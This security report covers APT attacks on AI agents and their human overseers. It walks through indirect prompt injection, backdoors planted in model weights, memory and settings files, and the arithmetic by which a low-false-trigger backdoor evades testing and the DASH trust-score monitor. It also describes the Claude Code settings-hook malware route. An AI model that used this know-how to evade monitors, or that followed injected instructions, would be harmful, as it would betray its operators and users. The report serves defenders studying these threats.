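# Advanced persistent threats against AI agents and the people who work with them

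## Who the attackers are and the three ways in

An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a skilled, well-resourced attacker, often backed by a state, who aims to stay inside a target unnoticed for a long time. The term comes from computer network security. Many organisations now give part of their work to AI agents, which are language models that repeatedly call tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or a file editor, and use the results to decide what to do next. These agents are attractive targets for APTs because they often hold passwords, read material written by strangers, and act without a person approving each step. An attacker can plant something harmful in the AI component, deceive a person who runs or checks the system, or put false data into the messages that agents exchange.

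### Patient attackers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *advanced persistent threat* as an attacker with expertise and resources who combines technical, physical and deceptive lines of attack, pursues the same objectives repeatedly over a long period, and adapts when defenders resist. The attacker may aim to steal information, damage an operation, or only get into position to do so later. An intruder who has done no visible harm may therefore have already achieved their aim.

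An opportunistic attacker, such as a ransom gang, scans the internet for any machine with a known flaw and moves on if a company has patched its machines. A ransom gang has little need to hide, because its ransom note will reveal the break-in anyway. An APT, whose main fear is discovery, wants one particular organisation's mail, source code or keys, and still wants them after a failed attempt or an eviction.

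CISA, NSA, and Cyber Centre's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025) reconstructs one such intrusion, which the three agencies (two American, one Canadian) attribute to Chinese state-sponsored hackers. On 11 April 2024 the intruders were running commands on a web server at the edge of the victim's network through a small malicious script. The incident data does not show how they first got in. The same day they used the credentials of a service account, which is an account for a program rather than a person, to reach a server that controls logins, and copied its database of accounts. A day later they used a second service account to reach the equivalent server on the internal network. They copied that database too, extracted an outside IT contractor's credentials from it, and used them to log in to the management console for the organisation's virtual machines. There they installed BRICKSTORM, a program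 that gave them remote control, and edited a startup file so that it ran at every boot. They also stole cryptographic keys from a server that confirms users' identities. They had access until at least 3 September 2025, nearly seventeen months later.

*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reports that the BRICKSTORM intrusions investigated by Google's Mandiant team went undetected for an average of 393 days, and attributes them to suspected China-linked groups. In many cases the victims' logs from the first days had expired before anyone looked, so nobody could establish how the attackers got in. After one victim had begun investigating, the attackers installed a new copy of the malware with a timer set to keep it silent until a date months later. A clean-up team looking for suspicious live connections before that date would find none from that copy.

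### What an agent is made of

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file. The harness, which is the software around the model, makes it an agent by supplying its context and executing the tool calls it produces. The context is all the text the model has to work from at a given moment.

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent why a test fails. The harness sends the model the standing instructions, the programmer's request and a list of available tools. The model outputs a request to run the test, in a format the harness recognises. The harness runs the test, adds the error message to the context and calls the model again. The model then outputs a request to open the file mentioned in the error message, and the cycle continues until the model produces a final answer. Many harnesses also have a memory, which stores notes from earlier sessions and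 adds them to the context when they seem relevant to a later task. When several agents work together, each agent's messages enter the others' contexts as more text.

Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) describe how this loop affects security in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*. A plain chatbot's failure often ends with a bad answer, unless a person or another program acts on it. In an agent, a bad input can lead to a bad decision, which can change a file or a saved memory. The agent can later read that file or memory as a fact about its surroundings.

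The programmer's request, the error message and a web page all reach the model as one stream of text. The harness labels the pieces, but the model has no separate channel for instructions. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a log, and the agent may follow them. This is called indirect prompt injection, and the attacker doesn't need access to the agent to do it. For example, a user asks an agent to compare hotels, and one hotel's page contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the user's recent mail. If the agent can send mail, it may do so. Developers train models to give such text less weight than the user's request. This makes an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out, and an attacker with months to spend can try many wordings.

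### Attacking agents and attacking with agents

Much of the news about AI and hacking covers attackers who use AI, or an AI company's services, in their attacks. Two of these cases are easy to confuse with attacks on agents.

Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes malware that its incident responders found in July 2025, in a network where the attackers had already spent several months, apparently for espionage. Defenders watch for malware contacting unfamiliar servers to receive orders. SesameOp instead received its orders through an OpenAI account. OpenAI's Assistants interface lets developers store custom assistants and messages, and the attackers used that storage to exchange commands and results with the malware. The malware checked the account for an entry that held either an order to wait or a pointer to an encrypted message. If it found a pointer, it fetched the message, deleted it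 from the account, ran the command on the infected machine, and posted the encrypted result for the attackers to collect. None of this involved a language model. OpenAI disabled the account, and the two companies classed the case as misuse of a working feature rather than a flaw that needed a patch.

ARTEX uses language models on the attacker's side. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*, summarising an FBI alert of 13 November 2026, describes it as an open-source framework for penetration testing (breaking into a system with the owner's permission, to find its weaknesses). A user states an objective in plain language, and autonomous agents turn it into commands. ARTEX has no model of its own and connects to outside ones, most often Chinese. Its developer released it in July and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate. Some intruders who used it went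 from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

On 4 December The New York Times reported that US officials suspect China-linked hackers of using ARTEX against several US agencies, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. China denies it. So far there is little public evidence for the claim. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* notes that the FBI's alert did not connect ARTEX to these breaches or attribute them to China. Microsoft has separately reported that a China-aligned group used the tool against hundreds of organisations, but this does not show that the same group broke into the agencies. Investigators have not yet determined whether the hackers obtained anything particularly sensitive.

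Tools like ARTEX make attacks faster and increase the number of victims, but they don't change the methods attackers use or the weaknesses they target, according to a CISA alert covered in MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. In Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, Google's analysts judge that the frameworks currently "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch, though the analysts expect that to change. The difference between three hours and 393 days gives a fair sense of how far this style is from that of the classic APT.

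CISA's advice against such frameworks is to put fewer systems on the open internet, patch the important flaws first, use logins that resist phishing and limit what each account can reach. Only the last of these helps much against an agent that already has legitimate access inside the network and follows instructions in something it has read.

### Three ways in

The first way in is through an AI component, which may be the model, a plug-in, a settings file or the agent's memory. In a common case, a developer who needs a model for the company's kind of documents finds a free checkpoint (a saved set of model weights that others can download and run), tries it on a few dozen tasks, likes the results and starts using it. Whoever trained that checkpoint now has some influence over what happens inside the company, and the developer cannot tell from reading the weights what else the model has learned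 to do.

People are the second way in. Attackers use social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring a person into doing what they need. Often, an attacker phones an employee, claims to be from the help desk, and asks them to approve a login request that has just appeared on their phone. A slower method is to get a job at the organisation. Microsoft has tracked North Korean IT workers, under the name Jasper Sleet, who put AI-swapped faces into stolen identity documents and use voice-changing software in interviews. Once hired, they keep their access by using AI to answer colleagues and keep up with the work. Organisations that rely on agents still need people to approve the agents' actions, maintain their code and read their alerts, and attackers can target any of these people.

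The third way in is through communication. A fraudster who has broken into a supplier's mailbox changes the bank details on a genuine invoice, and the clerk who pays it follows every procedure correctly. Agents can be deceived in the same way. If a stock-keeping agent reports to a purchasing agent and an attacker alters one figure in transit, the purchasing agent orders a thousand parts that nobody needs. False data injection means inserting or altering data so that its receiver, human or machine, acts on false information. It is harder to filter than a prompt injection because a wrong number contains no instruction for a filter to detect.

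A patient attacker has no reason to use only one of these three ways in. Talking a person into installing a component uses two at once, and the DASH threat model, which its designers worked out on a simulated surveillance team, covers all three. Research has covered them unevenly. Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies and looked closely at 22 that had released code, prompts or data. Most of the evidence concerned attacks on a single agent through its prompts, memory or tools. There was less on the attacks an APT would favour, which are long-running, pass between people and agents, or target complex groups of agents. Baek and colleagues note that this describes the studies they selected, not the whole field.

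### Backdoors and how to measure them

In ordinary malware, a backdoor is a program that gives the attacker lasting access, as BRICKSTORM did. In an AI system, it is a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a condition set by the attacker is met. The input that activates it is the trigger, and the harmful action is the payload. A trigger can be an odd phrase, a date, a file name or a whole kind of task. The payload might be a flaw inserted into otherwise good code, or an alert that the agent marks as harmless.

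Attackers can plant a backdoor in a model by altering some of its training examples. The poison rate is the share of examples they alter. The attack success rate is how often the payload appears when the trigger is present, and the false-trigger rate is how often it appears without the trigger.

In a hypothetical case, an attacker alters 50 of 10,000 training examples, a poison rate of 0.5%. When tested, the finished model produces the payload in 180 of 200 tasks that contain the trigger, an attack success rate of 90%. It also produces the payload in 2 of 1,000 tasks without the trigger, a false-trigger rate of 0.2%.

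The success rate is the number that makes headlines, but for an attacker who wants to stay hidden the other one matters at least as much. Say the model handles 100,000 tasks in a year and the trigger turns up in 10 of them. The payload then appears about 9 times on purpose and about 200 times by accident, and each accident is a chance for somebody to notice. A careful attacker will work hard to push that 0.2% down. For the defender the arithmetic runs the other way. A tester who does not know the trigger and runs 100 ordinary tasks has only about an 18% chance of seeing the payload even once:

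$$1 - (1 - 0.002)^{100} \approx 0.18$$

With 1,000 tasks the chance rises to about 86%. If the false-trigger rate is zero, ordinary tasks will never reveal the backdoor, so a model can pass every quality test its buyer runs and still contain it.

How a defender can find and remove a backdoor depends on where it is. A backdoor in the weights is spread across many numbers produced by training, so there is no suspicious line to delete, and the owner has to retrain or replace the model. A backdoor in a settings file is readable text that anyone who opens the file can see. These files are part of a software project, and a coding agent or editor reads them, and may act on them, when somebody opens the project. Help Net Security reports real intrusions in which MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, a suspected North Korean cluster, altered coding agents' settings files to deliver malware. A backdoor in memory is a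 stored note that does nothing until a later task brings it back into the context. It can survive a restart, and even a change of model if the new model inherits the old notes, but deleting the entry removes it.

Ordinary malware such as BRICKSTORM needs no AI. It accepts commands from its operators and reinstalls itself if something stops it. Investigators can find the file and reverse-engineer it, which nobody can yet do as confidently with an AI model's weights.

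### What conventional security looks for

Most security tools check whether a file matches known malware, whether a program is starting processes or opening connections that are unusual for the machine, whether a person logged in with valid credentials from a plausible place, or whether software carries its publisher's digital signature. These checks stop a great deal of crime.

The BRICKSTORM intruders got past most of these defenses without AI. Yoder and colleagues never saw them use the same malware sample or control server on two victims, so lists of known bad files and addresses were of little use. Investigators later wrote pattern-matching rules that did find copies of the malware when run on appliances and backups. The intruders put their malware on network appliances that cannot run the usual monitoring software, and they moved around using real credentials. In at least two cases,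 they cloned a sensitive server and read files from the copy without switching it on, so its security software never ran.

An attacker who has compromised an agent needs much less of this craft. For example, a coding agent with a backdoor in its weights runs inside a signed program from a known vendor, started by a developer with a valid login. The agent routinely opens shells, installs packages and contacts outside servers as part of its job. When the trigger appears and the agent copies a secret key into an outgoing request, the monitoring software records a familiar program doing a familiar kind of thing. An antivirus scanner has no known pattern to match in the weights. A cryptographic signature on the weights would be useful because it would prove who published the file and that nobody has altered it since, but it would be just as valid if the publisher had trained the backdoor in.

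The same goes for people. A Jasper Sleet worker logs in with the account the employer issued and opens the repositories the job requires. When an attacker talks a maintainer into accepting a bad change, the maintainer approves it with their own credentials. Access control checks who is acting and what they may do, but it can't determine why they are acting.

Attacks are easier to detect when defenders can specify exactly what normal activity looks like. Yoder and colleagues advise watching appliances' management addresses, which have almost no reason to contact the internet except to fetch updates and send crash reports, so any other connection warrants forensic investigation. After SesameOp, Microsoft published a search that lists which programs on a network connect to OpenAI, from how many devices and on how many days. This helps defenders spot programs that have no reason to connect. Both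 checks depend on the monitored system having a narrow job, but a general-purpose agent does many kinds of work. To judge whether one of its actions is suspicious, a defender has to know what task someone gave it and what it had just read, and a list of processes and logins doesn't include that information.

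## A simulated surveillance team attacked on all three routes

A defender who can't tell from the logs whether an attacker controls a team member can test that member. *DASH* (Wan, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence built around such tests, called bait tasks. A bait task looks routine, but the defender already knows the right answer, so a wrong one suggests a compromise. The team in the study does surveillance with robot vehicles. Its attacker is an APT that plants a backdoor in the team's AI, deceives its human analyst and feeds false data into the vehicles' radio messages. The study was done entirely in simulation, with no real vehicles or analyst.

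### The team and who checks whom

The team has several unmanned ground vehicles with cameras, an AI agent, a human analyst and a command center. The "AI agent" is an image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into categories. It isn't a language model and has no shell or browser, so "classifier" is a clearer name.

On a mission, the team has to find a set number of targets, for example ten suspicious cars, within a time limit. The command center gives each vehicle an area to cover. A vehicle that spots a possible target sends a picture to the classifier, and its neighbours may drive over to photograph the object from other angles. For each picture, the classifier outputs a degree of belief in every category and a figure $u$ for its uncertainty, all of which add up to 1. If $u$ is above 0.25, the classifier asks the analyst for help, and the analyst supplies a probability for each category.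 The system combines the two:

$$P = b + a \cdot u$$

Here $b$ is the classifier's belief in a category and $a$ is the analyst's probability for it. Suppose the classifier's beliefs are 0.5 for a truck and 0.1 for a car, with an uncertainty $u$ of 0.4, while the analyst is 80% sure of a car and 20% sure of a truck. The truck gets 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.58, and the car gets 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.42. The truck scores higher despite the analyst's firm opinion, because the analyst's probabilities are multiplied by the classifier's uncertainty. This limits the damage that a deceived analyst can do, but it also limits how much an honest analyst can correct a backdoored classifier that is confidently wrong. If $u$ is 0.25 or less, the classifier doesn't query the analyst at all.

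Vehicles check each other's pictures, the classifier judges the pictures, the analyst helps with the doubtful ones, and the command center compares the classifier's answers with the analyst's. Nobody checks the command center. Wan and colleagues assume that it is secure because it runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. This is a big assumption, because the command center assigns the tasks, holds the answers to the baits, keeps the trust scores and orders the recoveries. An attacker who controlled it could remove the honest members and keep the compromised ones. Real intruders look for systems like this, as the BRICKSTORM attackers did when they targeted the servers that control logins.

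The simulated attacker reaches the classifier through its training code. During training, this code computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Tampered code can add a hidden second goal to the loss, so that the finished model misclassifies certain inputs and performs normally on everything else. It can also wait until training is nearly over to add this goal, which makes the tampering harder to spot. The attacker uses social engineering against the analyst, gathering personal details from social media, building a credible relationship, and then applying pressure or offering incentives. The vehicles' weak point is their radio link. The attacker studies the traffic and then injects false positions, detections or status reports, or adds noise that spoils the pictures.

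### Trust, baits and recovery

The team coordinates through a shared record that Wan and colleagues call a shared mental model, a term from the psychology of human teams. Each member keeps notes on the task (maps, detected objects, results) and on the team (roles, locations, energy levels, trust), and the command center merges these notes. Every member has a trust score between 0 and 1. The classifier processes pictures from high-trust vehicles first, and a member's score is also the probability that it receives any given piece of information in full.

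Each kind of member has its own bait task and its own recovery:

| Member | Bait task | After a failure | Time out of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground vehicle | Photograph an object that the command center has placed | Remote reinstallation of its software | 2 missions |
| Classifier | Judge a false detection made up for the test, with the analyst cross-checking | Inspection of its code and retraining from scratch | 3 missions |
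| Analyst | Classify a picture that the team has already validated | Replacement by a standby analyst | 5 missions |

Retraining has to start from scratch, with verified data and software, because some triggers survive further training of the same weights. Meanwhile, the team can use five standby vehicles, three standby classifiers and alternate analysts. A standby classifier helps only if its developers trained it separately, because a copy of the first one, or another classifier built with the same tampered code, would contain the same backdoor.

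The command center calculates each member's trust as follows:

$$T = \frac{N_C + 10}{N_{\text{total}} + 10} \times e^{-0.001t}$$

$N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of tasks the member has completed, $N_C$ is the number on which its output matched the consensus, and $t$ is the elapsed time. The two 10s give a new member a score of 1 and soften the effect of early mistakes. (Wan and colleagues also write that vehicles start at about 0.5, which the formula doesn't allow.) The last factor slowly lowers every member's score. When a score falls below 0.3, the command center issues a bait. A member that passes has its score reset to 1, and one that fails goes into recovery.

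In the published pseudocode, $N_C$ goes up when the classifier and the analyst agree, whether or not they are right. If a backdoored classifier labels a truck as an animal and an honest analyst corrects it, the disagreement counts against both of them and the vehicle that took the picture. An attacker who controls both the classifier and the analyst can improve all three records by having them agree on the wrong label.

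### What the simulations found

Wan and colleagues compared full DASH with three weaker schemes. One has the shared record but no baits, and starts a recovery as soon as a score falls below 0.3. Another has trust scores and recoveries, but its vehicles share no information and its classifier works without the analyst's help. The third, the baseline, has no defence. They ran each scheme 100 times, with 200 missions per run. An attack had a 30% chance of succeeding against a vehicle, 10% against the classifier and 5% against the analyst.

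These percentages are assumptions. A vehicle with an exposed radio link is plausibly the easiest target, but nothing in the paper supports making a trained analyst half as vulnerable as the classifier, and the 5% does not come from measured rates of human deception. The backdoor is equally abstract, since the simulation settings list a 10% chance of it getting in but no trigger, attack success rate or false-trigger rate.

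The classifier was a real neural network, trained on 6,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Wan and colleagues name its five target types as car, truck, human, animal and tree. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) lists the CIFAR-10 categories as airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. None of these is people or trees, so it is unclear how the classifier could have learned those two types. The pictures are also only 32 by 32 pixels, which makes them very different from surveillance footage.

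The clearest comparison comes from a test in which the researchers raised the chances of compromise to roughly 60% for vehicles, 40% for the classifier and 20% for the analyst, with attacks on roughly 40% of tasks.

| Scheme | Missions that succeeded | Vehicles compromised | Classifier compromised | Analyst compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DASH | over 80% | 65% | 10% | under 2% |
| No baits | 60% | nearly 100% | 55% | 30% |
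| No sharing and no baits | 20% | nearly 100% | 80% | 65% |
| No defence | 10% | nearly 100% | 95% | 90% |

About 40 points of DASH's improvement in mission success come from ordinary teamwork (sharing information and asking the analyst for help), and about 20 come from the baits.

For missions under the heaviest attack, the paper gives three different success rates: about 80% in the abstract, about 70% in the results section and about 60% in the conclusion. The 80% may come from the test in the table, where the members were unusually vulnerable but the attack rate was moderate. The other two figures both describe attacks on every task, so at least one must be wrong. The baseline succeeds around 10% of the time or less in every version, so the ranking of the schemes is more trustworthy than any single figure.

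The baits also helped more than the published rules suggest. At a score of 0.3, the scheme without baits repairs or replaces the member immediately, while DASH only tests it. DASH should therefore intervene less readily, yet its classifier spent far less time compromised. The most likely explanation is that the simulated team received more baits than the trust rules call for. Under those rules, a member gets a bait only after a low score, but Wan and colleagues also describe testing the analyst periodically and mixing baits into ordinary work. They don't report how many baits each member received.

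DASH costs more to run than the other schemes. Wan and colleagues put the difference at 20–30%, rising to about 50% when the members were most vulnerable. In the paper's arbitrary units, a judgment by the classifier costs 0.1 and one by the analyst costs 1. The system is supposed to maximise weighted mission success minus weighted cost. In the paper's example, the classifier alone succeeds 67% of the time at a cost of 0.3, while human review succeeds every time at a cost of 3. With weights of 0.7 for success and 0.3 for cost, the classifier scores 0.38 and human review scores −0.2, so the system selects the option that fails a third of the time. A team tuned like this would consult its analyst as little as possible, even though the analyst is its main check on a backdoored classifier.

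The simulated attacker isn't very patient, either. The attack rate is the share of tasks under attack, and its lowest setting above zero is one task in ten. An attacker who interfered that often would be unlikely to stay hidden for 393 days, the average in Mandiant's BRICKSTORM cases. Wan and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the defence or run trials with real vehicles and people, and they leave both to future work.

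### How the trust score treats a careful attacker

We can use the formula to check what the simulations left out. We calculated the figures below ourselves, using one time step per task, as the pseudocode does.

Start with a member that gets every task wrong. After 22 tasks its score is just above 0.3, and after 23 it is below:

$$\frac{0 + 10}{23 + 10} \times e^{-0.023} \approx 0.296$$

The command center issues a bait, the member presumably gets that wrong too, and recovery begins. Against crude sabotage the system works as intended.

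Now take a backdoored classifier that is wrong only when its trigger appears, and suppose that this happens in 10 of 200 tasks, or 5%:

$$\frac{190 + 10}{200 + 10} \times e^{-0.2} \approx 0.78$$

A classifier that gets all 200 right scores 0.82. The two scores are close, and both are so far above 0.3 that neither classifier is ever given a bait. The backdoored classifier still receives 78% of the team's information in full, compared with 82% for the honest one. A member's score can be below 0.3 after 200 tasks only if it was wrong on at least 134 of them.

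Every score eventually falls below 0.3 because of the decay. The perfect classifier gets its first bait after 1,204 tasks and the backdoored one after 1,154. The decay causes nearly all of the drop in both cases, and the backdoored classifier's errors bring its first bait forward by only 50 tasks.

Waiting also helps the attacker, because a good record slows the later drop in a member's score, and an APT has time to build one. If a member does 200 tasks correctly and then gets everything wrong, its score falls below 0.3 only after 241 wrong answers, about ten times as many as for a newcomer.

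An obvious fix is to make mistakes count for more than successes. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for teams of language-model agents, some of which behave well until a trigger appears. One model screens the instructions that agents send each other and refers doubtful ones to a jury of trusted agents. An unsafe instruction lowers the sender's trust much more than a safe one raises it. The cut-off in the paper's example is 0.3, as in DASH. The system blocked 92.4% of attacks, averaged over several models and agent frameworks, but in a detailed case with 20 attacks spread over 100 turns, it isolated the attacking agent only at turn 69. The attacks were also adapted from openly harmful requests, which a screening model has a fair chance of recognising, whereas a wrong label on one truck would give it much less evidence of an attack.

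Heavier penalties also hurt honest members, because honest members make mistakes. In *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10*, a person who sorted 400 pictures of the same kind got about 94% right, and some of the pictures are impossible to make out. An analyst who is wrong on 6% of 200 tasks has a DASH score of 0.77, slightly below the backdoored classifier's 0.78. Any cut-off that excludes the classifier would therefore exclude the analyst too, and heavier penalties would push the analyst's score further below the classifier's.

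### Why a bait can miss a backdoor

Suppose the command center sends out baits anyway, without waiting for a low score. The attacker has trained the classifier to label any truck with a certain marking on its roof as an animal. The bait is a picture of an ordinary truck, which the classifier labels correctly because the marking is absent. It passes, its trust goes back to 1, and the system wipes the record of its earlier errors. The classifier then labels the next marked truck as an animal, and the system accepts the label because the classifier's trust is 1.

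Bait without the trigger leaves the defender worse off than no bait at all, because a clean record replaces a weak sign of trouble. Issuing more baits doesn't help much unless some contain the trigger, and the defender doesn't know what the trigger is.

It matters whether errors are random or triggered. The idea of testing workers with known answers is older than DASH. Sarmenta, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used it in Bayanihan, a system that spread large calculations over volunteers' computers, some of which might return false results on purpose. If a saboteur lies at random on 5% of tasks, each bait has a 5% chance of catching it, and 45 baits have a 90% chance of catching it at least once:

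$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{45} \approx 0.90$$

A backdoored classifier with a false-trigger rate of zero may be wrong just as often in its real work, but baits and other ordinary tasks that lack the trigger will never reveal the backdoor.

People can be wrong selectively as well. An analyst who believes an attacker's story about one convoy will classify everything else honestly, including the baits. An analyst knowingly working for the attacker only has to recognise the baits, and DASH makes this easier than it should be by using pictures the team has already validated, which the analyst may remember.

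Under DASH, an analyst who fails a single bait is replaced immediately. But even an honest analyst with 94% accuracy would have a 71% chance of failing at least one of 20 baits, although easier pictures would lower that chance. Peterson and colleagues were more lenient with the people who labelled pictures for them. Each person labelled 200 pictures, with an obvious one as a check every 20 trials, and the researchers excluded only the 14 people out of 2,571 who scored below 75% on the checks.

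Airports have by far the most experience with baits for human analysts. Their X-ray machines project fake weapons and bombs into pictures of real luggage and record whether the screener notices. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) studied about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners' results on the fake threats predicted how well they caught real prohibited items smuggled in during covert tests, so baits can partly measure how well a person does the job.

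But it took about 100 tests per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between people and the rest from chance. Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 good enough for a first indication, but for decisions that affect somebody's job they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. The standard formula for lengthening a test, which fitted their data, gives roughly 170 tests for 0.8 and 390 for 0.9. The airport placed fake threats in about 3% of bags, so a screener would have to look at nearly 6,000 bags to complete 170 tests. The tests also measure only skill, so a screener who has agreed to let one bag through could still have an excellent score.

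DASH also treats the compromise of each member as a separate event with its own fixed probability. In a real team, a compromised AI could influence the people around it. *Learning to Lie* (2025) reports experiments in which people played a strategy game with a malicious AI teammate. The researchers modelled how the teammates' influence on one another changed over time, used reinforcement learning to plan attacks from these models, and found that the attacks damaged the teams' performance. If the same thing happened in the surveillance team, the analyst would gradually start to agree with the classifier's false labels, and DASH would treat their agreement as a reason to trust both.

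### What baits are good for

Baits are still worth using. Many attackers are not subtle, and a vehicle that sends invented data will struggle to return a picture of an object it never photographed. The defender only needs to ask a question and check the answer, so baits work without access to a model's weights. This helps when an outside vendor owns the model or when nobody knows how to read the weights. The same method works for robots, software and people.

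Testing members before a recovery also protects honest ones from false accusations. Li and colleagues tried a version of their system that isolated an agent after a single failed check. It blocked 94.8% of attacks, slightly more than the gradual version, but it wrongly flagged 15.3% of harmless tasks, compared with 2.2%. The share of tasks that the team completed fell from 84.9% to 66.5%. When replacing an analyst uses up five missions, a quick second check is worthwhile, as long as passing it doesn't erase the evidence that prompted it.

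Other checks can cover part of what baits miss. De Capitani di Vimercati, Foresti and colleagues analysed two ways of checking untrusted workers in distributed computing. "Sentinels" are tasks with known answers, like DASH's baits. "Twins" are real tasks that the defender gives to two workers to compare their results. Twins have an important advantage against backdoors because the defender doesn't have to guess the trigger, which the attacker supplies. When the marked truck appears, a second classifier, trained by other people on other data, will probably call it a truck, and the disagreement shows the defender which picture to check. However, the work has to be done twice, and the method fails if both classifiers have the same backdoor.

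A defender can also set traps for the payload. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) adds fake tools and fake passwords to a language-model agent's environment, along with lists of approved values for fields such as bank accounts and email domains. No legitimate task needs the fake tools, so an agent that calls one is almost certainly following somebody else's instructions. The traps stay in place during real work, so they can catch an attack as it happens, whatever triggered it.

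Rassul and Rashid tested this against indirect prompt injection in simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, using two older OpenAI models. The system caught 117 of the 129 attacks that GPT-4o-mini agents obeyed and all 125 that GPT-5-mini agents obeyed. It raised no false alarms in 485 normal runs, all on GPT-4o-mini. Some attacks included a warning that a tool was a trap, but agents still called the fake tools 87 times. However, GPT-5-mini obeyed no attacks in a separate comparison of the same size, so the paper's definition of a successful attack seems to change. On GPT-4o-mini, the approved lists raised 120 alarms, compared with 15 from the fake tools.

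These experiments did not include backdoors in a model's weights. Such a trap could catch a backdoored agent that tries to steal a password, if it takes the fake one. It would not catch the surveillance team's classifier, which never touches a tool or a password and can complete its sabotage by giving one wrong label.

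## Coding agents' settings files used to deliver malware

Attackers have both deceived employees and tampered with coding agents' settings in intrusions at cryptocurrency companies in North America and Europe. They tricked an employee into running a command, used that access to reach the company's internal code, and altered a settings file there so that a colleague's coding agent would download malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (16 November 2026) attributes these intrusions to MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, a suspected North Korean cluster. In the DASH simulations, by contrast, a fixed probability decided whether the attacker deceived the analyst or tampered with the classifier.

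Five months earlier, the Miasma worm (malware that spreads by itself) had planted similar files in public software projects. Its code came from a criminal group.

### From a fake recruiter to a colleague's coding agent

The attackers first posed as recruiters on job sites. Their profile photos contained SynthID watermarks, invisible marks that some image generators add to their output, so Google could confirm that the photos were AI-generated. The attackers then invited their targets to a meeting on a fake video-call site, which offered a "diagnostic" script to fix a supposed problem with the call. In this trick, which security researchers call ClickFix, victims run the malicious command themselves, so the attacker doesn't need to exploit a software flaw or send an attachment that a mail filter might block.

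Once inside, according to Help Net Security, the attackers moved into the company's internal repositories, which hold its projects' code and history. There they changed `.claude/settings.json`, a file that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads when it starts in a project. From then on, starting Claude Code in the project also downloaded SOMBERMEME, an ordinary malware backdoor like BRICKSTORM.

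The attackers used a built-in feature of Claude Code rather than a flaw in it. The settings file can contain hooks, which are shell commands that the harness runs at set moments, such as the start of a session. Teams use them for tasks like loading the right software versions. *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that, according to Claude Code's documentation, the file is meant to be stored in the repository so that the whole team has the same configuration. Anyone who can change the repository can therefore run a command on the computer of every colleague who starts Claude Code there.

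Google has not said which kind of hook the attackers used, and its report lists no technical signs that other companies could use to recognise SOMBERMEME. CoinLab's *Google reports AI-tool tampering in attacks on crypto firms* (2026) notes that Google's report also doesn't name the victims or say how much money they lost.

### An earlier fake meeting

Google used to track MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE as UNC1069, according to Google Cloud's list of renamed groups. An earlier intrusion by the group, at a financial technology company, shows in much more detail how the fake meetings work. In February, Inman and Hernandez (2026) reconstructed it for Google's Mandiant team in *UNC1069 Targets Cryptocurrency Sector with New Tooling and AI-Enabled Social Engineering*.

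The attackers had taken over a cryptocurrency executive's Telegram account and used it to message the victim. After building rapport, they sent a link for booking a 30-minute meeting, which took place on a copy of Zoom running on their own server. The victim reported seeing a video of another company's chief executive that appeared to be a deepfake, although Inman and Hernandez found no forensic evidence to confirm this. The call then seemed to have a sound problem, and the page listed troubleshooting commands for Mac and Windows. One of these commands started the infection.

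The attackers put seven kinds of malware on the victim's Mac, a large number for one person's computer. One program collected saved passwords, browser data, Telegram data and notes. Another installed a browser extension, disguised as a tool for editing Google Docs offline, that could record keystrokes and copy login cookies. Inman and Hernandez conclude that the group wanted to steal cryptocurrency and to use the victim's identity to deceive other people. The group had already used the executive's stolen Telegram account this way.

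The Mac had no dedicated security monitoring, but the investigators could still work out the order of events because macOS's built-in antivirus software records programs that break its behavioural rules, including programs that the attackers later deleted. The software doesn't block programs for breaking those rules, so the record was useful only after the theft.

This intrusion targeted one person, but with the altered settings file, the group could reach a whole development team through one deceived employee. Larsen, a Google researcher, has reported that the group also reached developers on a larger scale by compromising Axios, a widely used JavaScript package.

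### Why the altered settings are hard to notice

Training might prevent employees from pasting commands from a stranger's website, because doing so is unusual, but starting Claude Code in the company's own repository is a normal way to begin work.

The settings file belongs in the project, so its presence raises no suspicion, and most people have little reason to reread it after setup. When the hook runs, it opens a shell and downloads something, which coding agents do routinely. The delivery therefore looks normal, although the backdoor itself might still trigger an alert.

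The altered file also stays in the repository after a security team changes the passwords and wipes the laptop of the employee who joined the fake meeting. If nobody checks the repository, anyone who later starts the agent there will install the backdoor again, including a new employee who downloads the project a month later.

To move around unnoticed, the attackers created personal access tokens for GitHub, a site where many companies keep their repositories. Such a token works like a password and lets a program act for a user. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* quotes Google as saying that the attackers generated the tokens, so they didn't steal them from Microsoft Copilot, the AI assistant they named them after. An administrator who saw "Copilot" in a long list of tokens could easily assume that somebody had connected another AI tool.

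The attack left Claude's weights unchanged, so searching them for a backdoor would find nothing. A hook can run without any output from the model, because the harness reads the settings file and executes the command itself. Training the model to refuse harmful requests therefore wouldn't have prevented the download.

### From "runs on install" to "runs on open"

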